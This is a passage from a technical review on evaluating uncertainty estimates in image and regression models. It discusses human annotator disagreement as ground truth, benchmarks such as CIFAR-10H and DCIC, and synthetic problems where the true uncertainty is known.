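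Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious picture every 20 images as an attention check, and discarded the answers of 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining 2,557 workers supplied 511,400 labels, an average of 51 per image (range 47 to 63). The task took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. People seldom disagree about sharp photographs of everyday things, so votes on those would contain little information.

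*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) combines CIFAR-10H with nine other datasets in a benchmark called DCIC. For FER+, a set of faces, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues had ten people choose one of eight emotions for each face (*Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, 2016). At first they stopped collecting labels for a face as soon as two people agreed, but the labels were poor. APPA-REAL contains guesses of people's ages from photographs and, according to ChaLearn's *Dataset description*, their real ages.

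| Dataset | What people judge | Images | Labels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Which of ten animals and vehicles | 10,000 | 51 |
| Plankton (DCIC) | Kind of plankton | 12,280 | 24 |
| Pig (DCIC) | Degree of injury to a tail | 10,237 | 7 |
| QualityMRI (DCIC) | Quality of a scan | 310 | 100 |
| FER+ | Emotion on a face | about 35,700 | up to 10 |
| APPA-REAL | Age of a face | 7,591 | 38 |

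Most of these figures are averages, which can mislead. For example, the plankton images have an average of 24 labels each, but the standard deviation is 44, so many of them must have far fewer than 24.

### Whether disagreement equals data uncertainty

Using the votes as p*(y|x) assumes that the share of people who choose each class equals the probability of that class given the image. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) notes that the CIFAR-10H votes reflect individual perception, although the classes are clearly separate by definition. A photographed animal has only one species, but the image can still leave the species uncertain because data uncertainty depends on the recorded pixels. Many different animals could have produced the same blurry picture, and p*(cat|x) is the share of cats among them.

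The harder problem is that the votes needn't match this share. Suppose the share is 70% and every annotator knows this. Each can click only one label, and the sensible choice is "cat", so the vote is unanimous and its entropy is zero, but the data uncertainty is 0.88 bits. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) similarly warns that people normally give discrete labels, so the variation in those labels may differ from the variation researchers want to measure.

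Careless annotators cause the opposite error. In a model from *Structured Credal Learning* (2026), each item has one true label, 0 or 1, and annotators report the wrong one independently with probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Two annotators then disagree with probability

ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁)

If two annotators each mislabel one item in ten, they disagree on 18% of items, even though every item is clear. Attention checks catch only the most careless annotators. With ten checks and a pass mark of 75%, someone who clicked at random on a tenth of the images would pass about 95% of the time.

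Annotators may also disagree because they lack knowledge. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* that human disagreement mixes data uncertainty and model uncertainty. They assume that ignorance plays little part when people classify cars and airplanes. That assumption is less safe for the plankton images, which volunteers labelled. Some of the disagreement may be the volunteers' own model uncertainty, which training in marine biology would reduce.

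Many annotators can also make the same mistake. Schmarje and colleagues show CIFAR-10 photographs whose recorded label is "cat". The share of annotators who chose "cat" ranges from 4% to 100%, and for four of the photographs the majority chose a dog, a frog or a deer. If the recorded labels are right, collecting more votes of the same kind for those four would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

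Despite these problems, the votes contain information about the images. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on either the votes or the usual single labels, and tested them on other CIFAR-10 images with ordinary labels. Training on the votes reduced the average logarithmic loss from 0.7 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. They also tried other kinds of soft labels, since any softening might reduce overconfidence, and concluded that the improvement came from the human information.

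### The question and the people who answer it

The instructions can change the label frequencies considerably. Two of the DCIC datasets come from the same project, in which members of the public tagged photographs of plants from Harvard's Arnold Arboretum. One dataset keeps only the answers of users who gave an image exactly one of six tags, and 88.6% of its labels agree with the majority. The other keeps the answers of users who gave several tags, and agreement falls to 66.5%, although the plants are no more ambiguous.

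Showing annotators a proposed class can change the labels they choose. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, showed at least 11 annotators a proposed class for each object in a photograph, and collected some labels without proposals for comparison. In one collection of everyday photographs, annotators chose the proposed class more often when they had seen the proposal, but in a collection of street scenes the effect was weak or absent.

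*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats annotation as a measurement. It counts disagreement among reliable, confident annotators as uncertainty in the item, and low reliability or confidence as noise in the measurement. Separating the two requires extra information about the annotators, such as their accuracy on questions with known answers.

Using the votes directly is most justified when the label is a matter of opinion. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept, and that in those cases the distribution of annotations is the ground truth. Someone still has to specify whose judgments count, because the distribution can depend on who the annotators are. The same paper cites evidence that annotators' demographics influence their judgments of politeness.

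In APPA-REAL, the average guess for a face has a standard error of only 0.3 years, so it is a stable estimate of how old the person looks. But *From Apparent to Real Age* found consistent differences between apparent and real age that depended on some attributes of the person in the photograph, so a network could match the guesses perfectly and still be wrong about people's real ages.

### How many votes are enough

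If the annotators are independent draws from the relevant population, each vote for a label with true frequency p has a variance of p(1 − p), as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) assumes. The share among n votes then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Small samples of votes also understate disagreement on average, as small ensembles do. The table shows both errors for a case where opinion is evenly divided and the true entropy is 1 bit.

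| Votes | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Average entropy of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.83 bits |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.92 bits |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.99 bits |

Even with fifty votes, the 95% range is about 0.36 to 0.64. Fifty annotators can also miss a minority opinion. If 2% of people would choose a second label, there is a 36% chance that none of the fifty will.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well annotators' votes predict new annotators' answers, using chest X-rays that five radiologists had each assessed. When three of the five agreed on a finding, three other radiologists matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the 60% that the vote suggests. When all five agreed, the others matched them 95% of the time instead of 100%. The votes predicted other experts' answers fairly well, but a unanimous vote overstated how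 often other experts would agree. This test doesn't show whether the majority was right about the patient.

On FER+, the majority of three votes matched the majority of all ten only 46% of the time, and five votes raised this to about 67%. Barsoum and colleagues also removed emotions with very few votes as outliers. If such a filter removes single votes, the label entropy of a face with a 9–1 split falls from 0.47 bits to zero.

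Sampling error also affects estimates of regret. Suppose a network correctly predicts 0.5 for a question that divides labelers evenly. Its true regret is zero, but its regret measured against the votes averages 0.17 bits with five votes and 0.015 bits with fifty. Researchers who compare networks using small sets of votes need to correct for this, or they will mistake noise in the votes for errors in the prediction.

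### Synthetic digits that people read differently

Researchers can avoid human votes by generating ambiguous images and computing their label probabilities. The Ambiguous-MNIST dataset blends the internal representations of two digits and turns the blend back into an image. A classifier trained on ordinary digits then provides the label probabilities.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (May 2026), Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio recruited 480 annotators to label these images. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, which let them express doubt. For example, a "yes" to 1 and an "unsure" to 7 can count as probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. The researchers collected about six annotations per image and excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks.

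The majority human label differed from the original label for about 33% of the synthetic images, compared with about 3% of ordinary MNIST digits. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. If 60% of people favor one digit over another and six people each choose one, the less popular digit will get more votes 18% of the time and the vote will tie 28% of the time. But chance can't explain the differences on images where all the annotators agreed. On these images, a small network trained on the human majority labels matched the human label 92.5% of the time and the synthetic label 78.1% of the time.

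The synthetic probabilities therefore poorly reflect how people see these images. That is a serious fault if the target is human perception, but it doesn't establish which answer is "true". MNIST's original labels record what the writer intended, and Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of a digit meant as a 7 that most observers may read as a 1. The writer's intention and readers' impressions have different label distributions, and votes estimate only the distribution of readers' impressions.

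### Eight vision models and human disagreement

In September 2026, Singh and Pakrashi published *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, which compares the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with the entropy of human votes in FER+ and CIFAR-10H. They trained the classifiers on one label per image. The rank correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and the vote entropy ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight classifiers gave correlations of 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+.

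"Model uncertainty" in their title means the entropy or the top probability of a single softmax output. Both measure total uncertainty, so the correlations don't test estimates of model uncertainty in the sense of doubt about p*(y|x). There is also no reason to expect that doubt to correlate with human disagreement generally. A network that had learned the annotator distribution exactly would have no model uncertainty about any image, even though people would still disagree.

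The results show that confident softmax outputs are a poor sign that people would agree. One reason is that Singh and Pakrashi trained on the majority label for each FER+ face. If 80% of people read a face as fearful, the majority of ten votes is "fear" about 97% of the time, so a network that predicts majority labels perfectly should give "fear" a probability of about 97% rather than 80%. In an earlier study, Mendes and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.24 on CIFAR-10H. Training on some of the human votes raised the correlation for their standard method from 0.22 to 0.34.

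Singh and Pakrashi also report that the eight classifiers were unanimous on 83.5% of CIFAR-10H images and the annotators on only 35.7%. This comparison is unfair to the classifiers, because 51 voters are less likely to be unanimous than eight. If every vote had an independent 2% chance of being a slip, eight voters would be unanimous 85% of the time and 51 voters 36% of the time, even with perfectly clear images. The FER+ figures are more informative because the numbers of voters are similar. The classifiers were unanimous on 56.3% of FER+ faces and people on 28.0%.

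Noise in the votes also prevents any method from reaching a correlation of 1, although better results than these are possible. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, used an ensemble of five larger networks on FER+ and split its entropy into the usual data and model terms. The data term correlated at 0.66 with annotator disagreement, measured as the share of votes against the majority.

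The model term also had a correlation of 0.59 with disagreement. This may partly reflect a real relationship between the two kinds of uncertainty rather than a failure to separate them, because networks make larger errors on ambiguous images. With the CIFAR-10H votes as the reference, Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the networks' actual regret and the data uncertainty, so even perfect estimates of the two quantities would be correlated.

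### What the votes can validate

Annotators' votes allow a fairly direct check of data uncertainty if the annotators and their instructions suit the question and each image has enough labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) recommends using proper scoring rules to compare predictions with the full annotator distribution. This check is done image by image, so it can reveal errors that calibration misses because they cancel out within a group.

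For model uncertainty, the votes provide only the regret of a particular predictor. Paplhám and colleagues use this regret to rank methods, but note that it combines the effects of too little data, an unsuitable model and imperfect training. Regret also measures how wrong the prediction was, which can differ from how uncertain the network should have been. For example, a forecaster who has seen only three throws of a coin may happen to name its exact probability of heads. The regret is then zero, even though the forecaster had too little data to be sure.

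A low regret on one image therefore doesn't show that a high estimate of model uncertainty was wrong. Averages over many images are more informative, as in Johnson and colleagues' comparison of predicted variances with actual squared errors.

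## Judging model uncertainty by the tasks it is used for

Few datasets have enough votes per image to estimate regret, so researchers usually test estimates of model uncertainty indirectly, by comparing methods on a task that good estimates should help with.

### Three tasks and their metrics

In *out-of-distribution detection*, researchers mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source, such as images of house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs. The usual metric is the AUROC, the probability that a random input from the other source gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

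In active learning, researchers train a network on a small labelled set, and people then label the inputs it is most uncertain about from a larger pool. The researchers retrain the network, repeat the process for several rounds and average its test accuracy over the rounds.

In *selective prediction*, the network abstains on its most uncertain inputs. Suppose it misclassifies 10 of 100 scans. If it abstains on 20 scans, including eight of those it would get wrong, its error rate on the remaining 80 is 2.5%. Abstaining on 20 random scans would leave the rate at about 10%. Researchers plot the error rate, or the average loss, against the share of inputs the network accepts, and measure the area under the curve.

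These tasks are popular largely because they need only ordinary labels, and out-of-distribution detection doesn't even need those.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using the same architecture for all methods on each dataset. For methods that produce a second-order distribution, they tried fourteen ways of turning it into one number and used the best for each task.

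They tested estimates of model uncertainty by using them to detect ImageNet photographs corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. The *Mahalanobis* method, which measures distance from the training classes in the network's hidden layers, did best. It was also the only method whose developers' procedure includes training on examples of the corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were slightly stronger. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which also relies on hidden representations, did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675.

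Estimates of data uncertainty were compared with the entropy of human labels. On ImageNet, almost every method's estimates had a rank correlation with this entropy of between 0.37 and 0.46, but the Mahalanobis scores were uncorrelated with it. In selective prediction, nearly all the methods did about as well as the entropy of a single ordinary network's predictions.

The main result is that the data and model terms of the entropy split were strongly correlated. Their rank correlation was at least 0.78 on ImageNet for all twelve methods with a second-order distribution, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that no method had separated the two kinds of uncertainty. They suggested combining two unrelated estimators instead. For example, the Mahalanobis score for model uncertainty and an ordinary network's entropy for data uncertainty had a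 correlation of only 0.15.

They also found that the best method changed with the task and the dataset. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

### The best possible score for each task

A method could do well on one task and badly on another because its estimates are poor, or because the tasks require different quantities. Paplhám and colleagues examined the second possibility by working out which score would be best for each task if everything were known. They added a fourth task, in which the network abstains to minimise its average regret on the inputs it accepts.

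| Task | Best possible score for an input x |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | How much more common x is in the other source than in the training source |
| Active learning | How much a label for x would reduce the retrained network's average loss |
| Selective prediction | The network's expected loss at x |
| Regret task | The network's regret at x |

The best score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_ood is the density of inputs in the other source and p_id is their density in the training source. By a result of Neyman and Pearson, no other score detects more of these inputs at the same false alarm rate. The ratio doesn't involve the labels. A cartoon of a cat may be very unlike the training photographs, and so have a high ratio, even if the network classifies it perfectly and its regret is zero.

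For active learning, the best score for a single label is the *expected error reduction*, the average fall in loss over all inputs after retraining. Suppose a rare kind of scan makes up one in 10,000 cases and has a regret of 0.5 bits, while a common kind makes up one in ten and has a regret of 0.05 bits. If a label removed all the regret for its own kind and changed nothing else, labelling a common scan would reduce the average loss a hundred times as much as labelling a rare one. If the aim is instead to learn about the network's weights, as in Houlsby and colleagues' method, the best score for a single label is mutual information.

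The expected loss in selective prediction is the sum of data uncertainty and regret. Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, so the data uncertainty is 1 bit and the regret is zero. The second is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the data uncertainty is zero and the regret is 0.86 bits. Selective prediction rejects the first image before the second, and the regret task rejects them in the opposite order.

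They also prove that these two tasks are the ends of a continuous family. If a developer wants to limit both the average loss and the average regret, the best score is

(1 − λ) × data uncertainty + λ × regret

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½, the order is that of selective prediction, and at λ = 1 only regret counts. For the two images above, the order switches at about λ = 0.54.

They built a regression problem to see how much the best scores differ in practice. It had one input between 0.01 and 1, and they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data. The curve oscillates rapidly near the left end, training points are very scarce around 0.4, and the noise is large on the right. They fitted a model to 50 points and then used each best score to select 20% of the inputs.

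Selective prediction rejected the noisy region, the regret task rejected places where the fitted curve was wrong, and detection flagged places with few training points. The inputs chosen for selective prediction overlapped by about 40% with those chosen for the regret task, and almost not at all with those chosen for detection or active learning. Every score was exact and the model class contained the true curve, so the differences came entirely from the tasks.

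### Why unfamiliar is not the same as uncertain

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a similar argument about detection alone. A classifier's output describes which of its classes an input belongs to, which may not reveal whether the input belongs to any of them. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Distances in its hidden layer separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

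Networks can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label may be right. Networks were much more uncertain about these photographs than about others in ImageNet. The networks' uncertainty distinguished photographs with several objects from photographs of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues argue that isolating model uncertainty does not solve this problem, because with unlimited training data the posterior shrinks to a single model and model uncertainty vanishes, while unfamiliar inputs still exist. When they used a Laplace approximation for the last layer of an image classifier, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew, until it was hardly better than a single network.

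This argument applies when the training data determine all the weights, as they eventually do for a small last layer. It doesn't apply to Young's problem, where a correct posterior always remains uncertain about input 1. Whether model uncertainty persists for unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the model class, and a detection benchmark doesn't show whether it should persist.

Estimating how common an input is in the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the best score also depends on how common the input is in the source of the other inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which training inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and other inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 are equally rare in the training data, but 2 is 7.4 times as common in the other source as in the training source, while −2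 is about 400 times as common in the training source as in the other. A detector that flags inputs that are rare in training has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for one that uses the ratio of the two densities.

They question whether detection is the right goal for many applications. A hospital that buys a new scanner usually wants the network to read the new scans correctly, not to flag them all. The 2024 benchmark has the same problem with its corrupted photographs, because a method loses points for being confident about a slightly blurred photograph even when the network classifies it correctly.

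Mistakes in constructing a benchmark can matter even more. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training set. Removing that class raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Fourteen methods on four tasks

Paplhám and colleagues then tested whether real methods rank differently on different tasks. They ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, measuring regret against the dataset's human labels. They repeated the comparison on the eight real datasets in DCIC and on the age guesses in APPA-REAL. The table gives the rank correlation between the regret ranking and the ranking from each other task. Images are called "near" if they resemble the training images and "far" if they don't.

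| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of near images | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Detection of far images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret ranking from another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that random variation in training explains little of the disagreement on CIFAR-10H. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 can't be distinguished from zero at the usual 5% level, and the value of 0.18 is also compatible with moderate agreement.

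Individual methods moved a long way between tasks. These are some of the ranks on CIFAR-10H, from 1 for the best to 14 for the worst:

| Method | Near images | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

On DCIC, deep deterministic uncertainty had the highest average AUROC for detection (0.92), but it ranked fourteenth of fifteen methods on the regret task when the networks were trained on the annotator distributions. This fits the theory, because the method estimates the density of the training data.

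The evidential network came first on regret, but the metric compares the order of a method's uncertainty estimates with the order of its own regrets and ignores how large those regrets are. Without this normalisation, the network came last because its predictions were far from the annotator distribution. It ranked its errors well, but they were large, and large errors may be easier to rank.

Regret isn't a single standard either, because it depends on the loss. Under the zero–one loss, for instance, it is zero whenever the network picks the most probable class. On CIFAR-10H, the correlations between regret rankings under different losses were only 0.25 to 0.44. Changing the loss can therefore alter the ranking almost as much as changing the task.

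The close agreement with selective prediction seems to be a property of these datasets. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the typical network's expected loss, and regret and loss had a rank correlation of 0.99 across images, so a score that ranked images well by one also ranked them well by the other. Training on annotator distributions brings predictions closer to the votes, which makes regret a smaller part of the loss. On Treeversity#6, one of the two plant datasets, regret's share fell to 23%, and the correlation between the two tasks' rankings of methods fell to 0.25. Selective prediction with ordinary labels can therefore replace the regret task when regret makes up most of the loss, but checking whether it does requires repeated labels.

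### Choosing labels by the true regret

If active learning is a good test of model uncertainty estimates, a perfect estimate should do well in it. Paplhám and colleagues could check this on DCIC because every image in the pool already had an annotator distribution. They computed the current network's true regret on each image and labelled the images with the highest regret.

With annotator distributions as training labels, accuracy averaged over the rounds stayed within 3% of the result for random selection. With one label per image, selecting by the true regret did worse than random selection in every training run on six of the seven datasets. Across both settings, standard scores such as the entropy of the same network's prediction beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

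One likely reason is that a network trained on single labels has its highest regret on ambiguous images, where it is too confident. Another single label for such an image can't teach the network that people disagree about it. The researchers also used different measures, calculating regret from logarithmic loss but judging the result by accuracy. On APPA-REAL, they used the absolute error in years for both, and choosing by the true regret beat random selection for all fourteen methods when the training labels were annotator distributions. However, ten of the methods did better with one of their own estimates than with the true regret.

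The active-learning ranking also reflects how well each method learns from few labels, because each one retrains its own network. Another comparison avoided this by using the same type of network with 31 different ways of choosing images. The accuracy results had a correlation of 0.76 with low regret in the retrained networks, but only 0.17 with how well the networks' uncertainty estimates ranked that regret. Active learning therefore mainly measures how accurate a network's predictions are, and provides little evidence of whether its uncertainty estimates identify the poor ones.

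### Whether correlated estimates are a failure

In the 2024 benchmark, a high correlation between the estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty counted as evidence that the two had not been separated. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may also be correlated, citing the correlation of 0.87 they found between data uncertainty and regret on CIFAR-10H.

A network trained on single labels can easily produce such a correlation, because its overconfidence increases regret most where people disagree. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for two images. If the first is certainly a cat, the data uncertainty is zero and the regret is 0.01 bits. If 60% of people see a cat in the second and the rest see a dog, the data uncertainty is 0.97 bits and the regret is 1.7 bits.

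Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated the objection and measured the correlation between the entropy of human labels and the spread of each method's predictions. It was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They treated this much correlation as unavoidable and attributed the rest to the formulas. But the spread is itself an estimate of model uncertainty, and if it is a poor one, its correlation with data uncertainty is weak evidence about the correlation between the true quantities.

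A better comparison is with what they call the bias, which is the divergence between the true label distribution and the centre of a method's predictions. This is the regret of that central prediction. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the bias and the entropy of human labels was above 0.59 for every method, and they acknowledged that this limits how far any method could separate the two. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.52, well below the correlation of 0.78 or more between the estimates. The objection is therefore strong for CIFAR-10 but much weaker for ImageNet.

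The true correlation also varies too much for any one value to serve as a standard. On CIFAR-10H, it was 0.22 with the zero–one loss instead of 0.87. With logarithmic loss and single training labels, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 across the DCIC datasets. A lower correlation between the estimates also didn't indicate better estimates on CIFAR-10H. The evidential network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.999, yet it ranked its regrets best. The method with the lowest correlation, −0.63, ranked its regrets worse than a random order would.

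Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, take the opposite view and regard the correlations as a structural fault that arises when both estimates come from the same predicted distribution. Their text classifiers have separate outputs for data and model uncertainty, and the trained parts share no weights. They train one output to predict the entropy of the annotators' labels and the other to predict the size of the network's errors. The correlation between the outputs fell to nearly zero, while it stayed above 0.7 for the standard methods.

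This shows that the correlation can be avoided, but not that it should be zero. Mukherjee and colleagues define model uncertainty as the divergence between the true and predicted distributions. This is the regret that correlated strongly with data uncertainty on CIFAR-10H. Their training target for model uncertainty also contains noise. If a statement is equally likely to get either of two labels and the network correctly predicts 0.5, the network's error is 0.5 whichever label is recorded, although its regret is zero. They recognise that uncorrelated outputs may be uninformative, and separately check that each output follows its intended target.

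Paplhám and colleagues propose testing whether separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty is useful. If a method estimates both well, then for every trade-off between loss and regret, some weighted sum of its estimates should be close to the best score. On two DCIC datasets where loss and regret rank the images differently, the best weighted sum was only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than the method's best single estimate. They reject the argument from correlation but reach a similar conclusion about current methods, on better evidence.

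### Whether usefulness is enough

Arguably, these problems don't matter if the estimates work well for the tasks they are used for. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that "there is no general uncertainty" and that each task needs its own estimator. Bickford Smith and colleagues also start from the decision to be made, and Paplhám and colleagues ask researchers to name the decision that an estimate should support.

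The reply is convincing for someone who can test the actual task. If a hospital wants its network to pass difficult scans to a doctor, it can count the errors that remain on its own scans. It does not need to know whether the scores measure data uncertainty, model uncertainty or a mixture. Likewise, a detector of faulty scanners can be excellent without measuring regret.

But success at a task is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. All the metrics in this section depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every estimate by four would change none of them. The ensemble in Johnson and colleagues' test greatly underestimated its squared error. If it had done so by the same factor for every image, no ranking metric could have revealed the problem. The size of an estimate matters when a developer is deciding whether more labels are worth buying, since an estimate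 four times too low could make a worthwhile purchase look wasteful.

Estimates that are useful on a benchmark may also be less useful in a new setting, as the different rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show. A developer who can't test the new setting in advance needs another reason to trust the estimates. The most direct reason would be that they match the correct values in a problem where those values are known.

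## Tests in constructed problems where the true uncertainty is known

An experimenter who writes the program that generates the data knows the true label distribution p*(y|x) and can calculate the data uncertainty at every input from it. True model uncertainty is harder to determine, because the experimenter must first choose a definition of it.

The experimenter can also choose the amount of noise. The procedure in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) computes a score for each class from artificial measurements, multiplies the scores by a gain and applies the softmax function. With a gain of 2, scores of 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With a gain of 5, they become 0.993 and 0.007. The procedure adjusts the gain until the lowest achievable error rate reaches a chosen target.

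Photographs need a more elaborate method. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a *normalizing flow* for each class. A normalizing flow is a network that turns random noise into images and can compute the exact probability density it assigns to any image. Bayes' rule converts these densities into label probabilities. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and are equally common, an image with three times the density under the "cat" flow as under the "dog" flow has a 0.75 probability of being a cat.

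In Khorasani and colleagues' generated images of cats, dogs and wild animals, the average data uncertainty was only 0.012 nats, so hardly any image was ambiguous. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, a convolutional network's regret fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats, while a vision transformer's fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. Khorasani and colleagues argue that noise hides such progress in ordinary loss curves. These figures don't support that explanation well, because even the convolutional network's final regret was about twice the data uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues also report that choosing examples by exact regret made active learning more efficient, unlike in Paplhám and colleagues' experiments with human labels. One possible reason is that a single label is usually enough to correct the network when images are this clear.

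Some experiments with artificial data don't use the known truth. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* checks its measures on a one-dimensional problem by looking at whether model uncertainty rises away from the training data and whether data uncertainty peaks where two generating curves are about equally likely. An estimate ten times too large everywhere would pass both checks.

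### Three definitions of true model uncertainty

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compare three definitions. Two of them use a *reference posterior*, the exact posterior under the process that generated the data. Write f* for the function that produced the data, f for any function that remains plausible, m for the mean of the reference posterior and a for the network's prediction, all at the same input. Under squared error, the definitions are:

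- *Posterior variance*, Var(f), measures how widely the plausible functions differ.
- *Regret*, (a − f*)², is the prediction's error against the one true function.
- *Expected regret*, E[(a − f)²], averages that error over all plausible functions.

The difference f − a is the sum of f − m and m − a. Since f − m averages to zero, squaring the sum and averaging gives

E[(a − f)²] = Var(f) + (a − m)²

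Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the *deployment gap*, the part of expected regret that comes from the predictor rather than from the shortage of data. Under logarithmic loss, the variance becomes the mutual information, and the gap becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior's average prediction to the network's.

An example with two coins shows how far the definitions can differ. For each coin, the prior treats all biases as equally plausible. One forecaster has seen two heads in three throws of the first coin and predicts heads with probability 0.9, which happens to be the true probability. Another has seen 200 heads in 300 throws of the second coin but predicts 0.5, although the true probability is 2/3.

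| Forecaster | Posterior variance | Regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 throws, predicts 0.9, truth 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 300 throws, predicts 0.5, truth 2/3 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

A lucky guess again looks better than it should when judged by regret. Posterior variance is misleading for the stubborn forecaster, who predicts poorly even though the data leave little uncertainty.

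Expected regret is a reasonable measure of reliability in both cases, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to collect more data. Almost all of the stubborn forecaster's expected regret of 0.028 is deployment gap, so another thousand throws would hardly reduce it. Expected regret also differs between forecasters with the same evidence. After the same three throws, a forecaster who predicts 0.6 has an expected regret of 0.04, less than a third of the lucky forecaster's.

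Wizgall and colleagues use expected regret as their main standard because it covers both too little data and a poor model. They also report results for the other two definitions.

### 312 tasks with a reference posterior

To get realistic inputs, Wizgall and colleagues took 13 public tables, including measurements of abalone, concrete and wine, with 4 to 21 input columns each. They kept the inputs but generated new targets. For each task, they drew a function from a prior, computed its values and added bell-shaped noise of known variance. They then conditioned the same prior on the resulting training set to get a posterior. Given this training set, the true function is a random draw from the posterior, so the posterior is correct by construction.

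They varied three things:

- The prior was a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees or a network with one hidden layer of 50 units.
- The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions or jumped at a boundary.
- The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the outermost fifth.

Together with the 13 tables, this gave 312 tasks, and they repeated each one ten times.

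The posterior has an exact formula for the Gaussian process, but the other two priors need random sampling, which can go wrong. The researchers therefore checked how often the true function fell inside the posterior's central 90% interval. It did so about 90% of the time for each prior, as it should. They also discarded network tasks if separate sampling runs disagreed.

The tests covered 17 methods, including linear models, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. Each method's settings were tuned to maximize the likelihood of held-out data, computed using the total predictive variance, so the tuning didn't select for a correct split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

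### What the estimates matched

The rank correlation between the estimates and the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty, and from 0.16 to 0.69 for model uncertainty measured as expected regret. The two methods that agreed best with both were a Gaussian process model with a second Gaussian process for the noise, and SNGP, the distance-based network described earlier, with an added output for the noise. The worst were an evidential network and a method called DEUP.

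DEUP, proposed by Lahlou and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the first one's squared errors on held-out data, then subtracts the noise to estimate model uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues had only one outcome per input, so they could subtract only a single average noise level. As a result, the variation in the noise remained in the estimate of model uncertainty in three of the four noise patterns. DEUP's low score partly reflects this setup, since two outcomes per input could have been used to estimate the noise at each input.

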